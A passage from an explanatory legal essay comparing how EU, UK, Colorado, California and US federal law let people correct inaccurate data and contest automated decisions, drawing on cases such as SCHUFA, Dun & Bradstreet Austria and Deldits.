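Article 18 lets a person insist that an organisation store a disputed value but not use it while checking whether it is correct. Lawyers call this *restriction*, and it has exceptions, including one for important public interests. Restriction would normally stop the council from refusing the woman because of the €12,405, but would not oblige it to pay her in the meantime. It also starts only when she disputes the value. The UK has kept the same article, but the parents in the Child Benefit checks first heard about the travel data after HMRC had stopped their payments.

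When an organisation corrects a value, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it disclosed the value to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell the person who those recipients are if she asks. The duty does not extend to the source of the data. If the council received a false income figure from another agency and corrected its own copy, Article 19 would not require it to tell that agency. The woman can ask the council where the figure came from and send the agency a second request. If the agency corrects its record, it then has the same duty to notify everyone it gave the figure to.

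None of these articles expressly requires the council to recalculate her benefit. To change the decision itself, she may need to file an ordinary appeal or rely on the rules on automated decisions.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 generally bans solely automated decisions with serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

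In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about Germany's largest credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a lender could try to avoid these rules by buying a score from an agency. The lender would say that its own employee took the decision, and the agency would say that it had only supplied a number. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score draws strongly on it, but a bank that reads the score alongside payslips and often departs from it may not.

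### What a person must be told to check the data

In Vienna, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and gave her a score that showed very good credit. The Austrian court that heard the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

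The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) distinguishes two rights that CK could use. The general right of access, in the opening words of Article 15, lets her see the personal data the agency holds about her and check that it is correct. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied. The explanation must allow her to understand which of her data the agency used.

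To challenge an error effectively, a customer needs both a copy of her data and an explanation of the decision. Suppose her file lists four home addresses in three years because the agency has merged her record with another woman's. She could see the false addresses in a copy of the data, but she would also need an explanation that frequent moves lower the score to know that they mattered. With the explanation alone, she might not realise that the agency thinks she has moved so often. If the agency also tells her that it would have approved her with one address, she knows which error to correct first.

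The Court suggested this kind of explanation, in which the agency says how far different data would have changed the result. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The list would have let her check that the agency treated people as it claimed. The Court of Justice did not give her a general right to all this. If an agency believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person can see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret.

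Even after the ruling, the customer has to notice for herself what data is missing. A list of the data an agency used does not include facts the agency never asked about, such as a steady job that would have outweighed her four addresses.

### What proof an organisation may demand

Two weeks later, the Court considered how much evidence a person must provide to have data corrected. The case, *Deldits*, concerned an Iranian known as VP, whom Hungary had recognised as a refugee in 2014 because of their transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that VP was born female and had a male gender identity, but the asylum authority registered VP as female. In 2022 it refused to correct the entry because VP had not proved they had undergone surgery, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), a press release on the judgment.

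The Court held that accuracy depends on why the authority collected the data, which the Hungarian court had to establish. If the purpose was to identify VP, the entry would appear to refer to the gender in which VP lived. Hungary could not refuse the correction on the ground that its law had no procedure for recognising a change of gender.

Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), an authority may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence that may reasonably be required" to show that the data is wrong, but it may never demand proof of surgery. The Court considered that a medical certificate could be sufficient, and the authority had relied on such certificates when it granted VP refugee status eight years earlier.

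The *Deldits* ruling is about gender identity, and a court might allow more demanding checks for a disputed income. But its test of reasonable evidence could also help in ordinary cases. For example, one of the documents HMRC asked for was a return ticket. If an organisation rejected a correction because a family that never flew did not have one, it would find it hard to argue that the demand was reasonable. British courts do not have to follow *Deldits*, but they may take it into account.

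The ruling has not settled every dispute over register entries, even in Hungary. EU Law Analysis (2026) describes a later case in which a woman relied on the ruling to seek a change to her "sex" entry in the country's personal data and address register. The entry came from her birth record, but she argued that the register recorded "sex" and not "sex at birth". The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, reportedly refused her request.

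### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has further rules for high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the rules relevant here, days before they were due to apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026).

| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement | Applies from |
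|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Developer | Training, validation and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Developer | A design that lets people understand, disregard and override the output | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Organisation using the system | Competent, trained assessors with authority, and relevant, sufficiently representative input data where the organisation controls it | 2 December 2027 |
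| 86 | Organisation using the system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives these postponed dates and a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply have a grace period that generally lasts until their design changes significantly.

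The start date for Article 86 is less certain. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. An organisation could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

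When Article 86 applies, it will fill a gap left by *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The GDPR's right to an explanation is limited to solely automated decisions, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that an assessor makes based on a system's output.

The AI Act gives people less protection than the GDPR against errors in their data, such as a misplaced decimal point. Article 26 requires input data to be relevant and representative but does not mention accuracy. Article 14 requires that assessors can override an output, but not that they can correct the data behind it. The Act also generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging.

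### The UK after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR's rules on accuracy, rectification, restriction and notice to recipients when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions without human involvement, although strict limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

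A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". When judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Much of the protection comes after the decision, when a family may already have lost its income. This makes the duty to hold accurate data more important, because it applies before the decision is made.

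The 2025 Act also requires an organisation to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search when someone asks to see their data, so an error in an old or badly indexed system may stay hidden. Since June 2026, however, organisations have had to provide a way to complain about their use of personal data and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

British law is also clearer than the GDPR about what "inaccurate" means. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines it as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". Even a correct record of an outward flight is arguably misleading if it is used alone to show that a family has emigrated.

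### Colorado and California

The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a right to dispute information in their credit files, and some states have passed wider laws.

Colorado adopted a broad AI law in 2024 that would have let people correct data used in important decisions about them, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps a right to correct data but applies only to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

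Suppose a letting company in Denver rejects a rental applicant in 2027 because its screening software attributed another woman's eviction to her. The company must explain the software's role within 30 days. If she asks, it must tell her how to obtain her data and correct anything factually wrong or materially inaccurate. It must also offer "meaningful human review" and reconsider the decision, but only to the extent commercially reasonable.

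The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider available and relevant primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. This definition is demanding and close to what the Dutch data protection authority recommends. Its weak point is that it requires the reviewer to have only enough information to understand the categories of input. Knowing that the software considered "rental history" will not reveal a false eviction record. The duty to consider primary evidence should help if somebody treats the eviction record as part of that evidence.

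The law has large exceptions. It does not cover technology used for fraud prevention, and most healthcare providers are exempt. An agency that flagged the woman in the rent example for fraud could argue that the law does not cover the flag, even though it delayed her payment. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new rights. Until 2030, he must generally give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the organisation broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

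The details were still unsettled in late 2026. The attorney general published proposed rules in August. These would turn the rights into detailed procedures, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026). He issued a revised draft on 6 October and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law's effective date, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026).

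In its submission for the hearing, the US Chamber of Commerce asked that the rules apply at least 12 months after their final publication. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber objects that this plan does not bind future enforcement and gives businesses nothing definite to plan for. It wants "knowing and repeated violations" to mean systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. That is a fair request from a business facing penalties, but the tenant's false eviction could easily be an isolated error, and she cannot sue under the Act herself.

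California's privacy law lets people ask businesses to correct inaccurate personal information, whether or not an algorithm has used it. Newer state rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, require notices and give people access to an explanation and a right to opt out. In some cases a business can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the opt-out. The rules do not create a separate right to correct the data used in a decision, and they do not cover government agencies.

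The next table compares what these laws require before and after someone complains.

| Law | Duty to check data before a complaint | Person's right to correct it | Covers simple rules such as averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Every reasonable step | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Relevance and representativeness only | No | Generally no |
| UK data protection law | Every reasonable step | Yes | Yes |
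| Colorado's 2026 Act | None | After an adverse decision | Probably |
| California's privacy law | No general duty of accuracy | Yes | Yes |

The US federal Privacy Act, a much older law, imposes the strictest duty to check data before acting on it. Under rules Congress added in 1988, an agency that finds a discrepancy by matching computer records generally may not cut a person's federal benefits on that basis alone. It must first verify the information independently, notify the person and give her time to contest it. A similar rule would have prevented many Robodebt debts. The US rule offers little to the voters whom SAVE flagged, because a voter registration is not a federal benefit payment.

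### Whether a prediction can be inaccurate

Colorado's law does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The tenant can have the eviction removed, but she has no right to have her score changed from 38 to 70. The GDPR has no such exclusion, but lawyers disagree about whether its right to rectification covers scores.

On a narrow view, only the record of an opinion has to be accurate. Legiscope, a compliance vendor, applies this to risk assessments, arguing that an organisation must accurately record what the assessment was, who made it and when, but need not guarantee that the judgement was right. *Nowak*, a 2017 Court of Justice ruling on exam scripts, gives this view some support. A candidate could not use the right to rectification to correct his wrong answers, because the script was meant to record what he knew on the day, but he could use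 it if the examiners had mixed up two scripts.

The European regulators' joint guidelines on automated decisions go further and apply the right to correction to the score as well as the input. In their example, a medical practice's software places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate if he never becomes ill, because it described only a likelihood. He may still add a statement to his file, for instance with the result of a more detailed examination.

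The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that existing law gave people too little control over such inferences. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", under which an organisation would have to show in advance that its data and methods were relevant and reliable enough for an important decision. This would shift some of the work from the person to the organisation. However, it is hard to decide how reliable the data and methods must be, and Colorado's legislators may have excluded scores partly to avoid disputes about this every time a loan is refused.

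Much of the dispute depends on whether the record contains a probability or a fact. Suppose a lender estimates that each of 100 borrowers has a 20 per cent chance of default, and 20 of them default. The estimate was right for the group, and the 80 who repaid cannot show that it was wrong for them. If only five default, the estimate was much too high, but a regulator would need access to all 100 files to discover this, and no borrower could discover it from her own.

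"Earned A$1,000 in this fortnight" was also inferred, but it is a factual claim about one person that her payslips can disprove. "Living abroad" and "not a citizen" are also factual claims that evidence can disprove. An organisation should not be able to refuse a correction because its software inferred the fact instead of copying it from a form. The purpose of the GDPR's accuracy rule supports this reading, and so does the British definition, which covers data that is misleading about any matter of fact.

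A score calculated from a false input is a simpler case, because the tenant doesn't have to prove that 70 is the right score for her. Once the company has removed the eviction, it can run the software again. Reconsidering her application with the old score would hardly count as a review. Colorado's law would be clearer if it expressly required the company to recalculate the score.

### Accurate data about an unusual person

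A right to have data corrected would not have given the strongest pupil in the class of ten her A-star in 2020, because the figures in the calculation were already correct.

Her best argument under the GDPR would be that the file was incomplete without her own coursework. But completeness depends on the purpose of the processing, and the exam board could reply that the file contained all the data the formula required. If the decision was solely automated, she could also contest it and ask for human intervention. The reviewer would then have to hear her, but the GDPR has no standard for deciding when a person differs enough from the group to deserve a different outcome. Cen and Raghavan tried to supply one with their right to be an exception, but no legislature has adopted it.

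Article 10 of the AI Act applies during development and requires developers to consider whether their data represents the people on whom the system will be used. This could help a group that the developer knows about, but it is less likely to help someone whose combination of circumstances nobody anticipated.

Other areas of law protect some people in exceptional cases. Disabled taxpayers whose high care costs repeatedly trigger an inspection might have a discrimination claim, because the inspection rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a disadvantage. A student who works only in the summer, or a strong pupil at a weak school, usually has no such claim.

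English public law comes closer to offering a general protection. A public body with discretion may adopt a rule for ordinary cases, but it must be willing to listen to someone with something new to say. This duty gives an assessor a legal reason to look at evidence that the algorithm has no field for. It does not bind private lenders, and it does not help when legislation leaves the public body no discretion.
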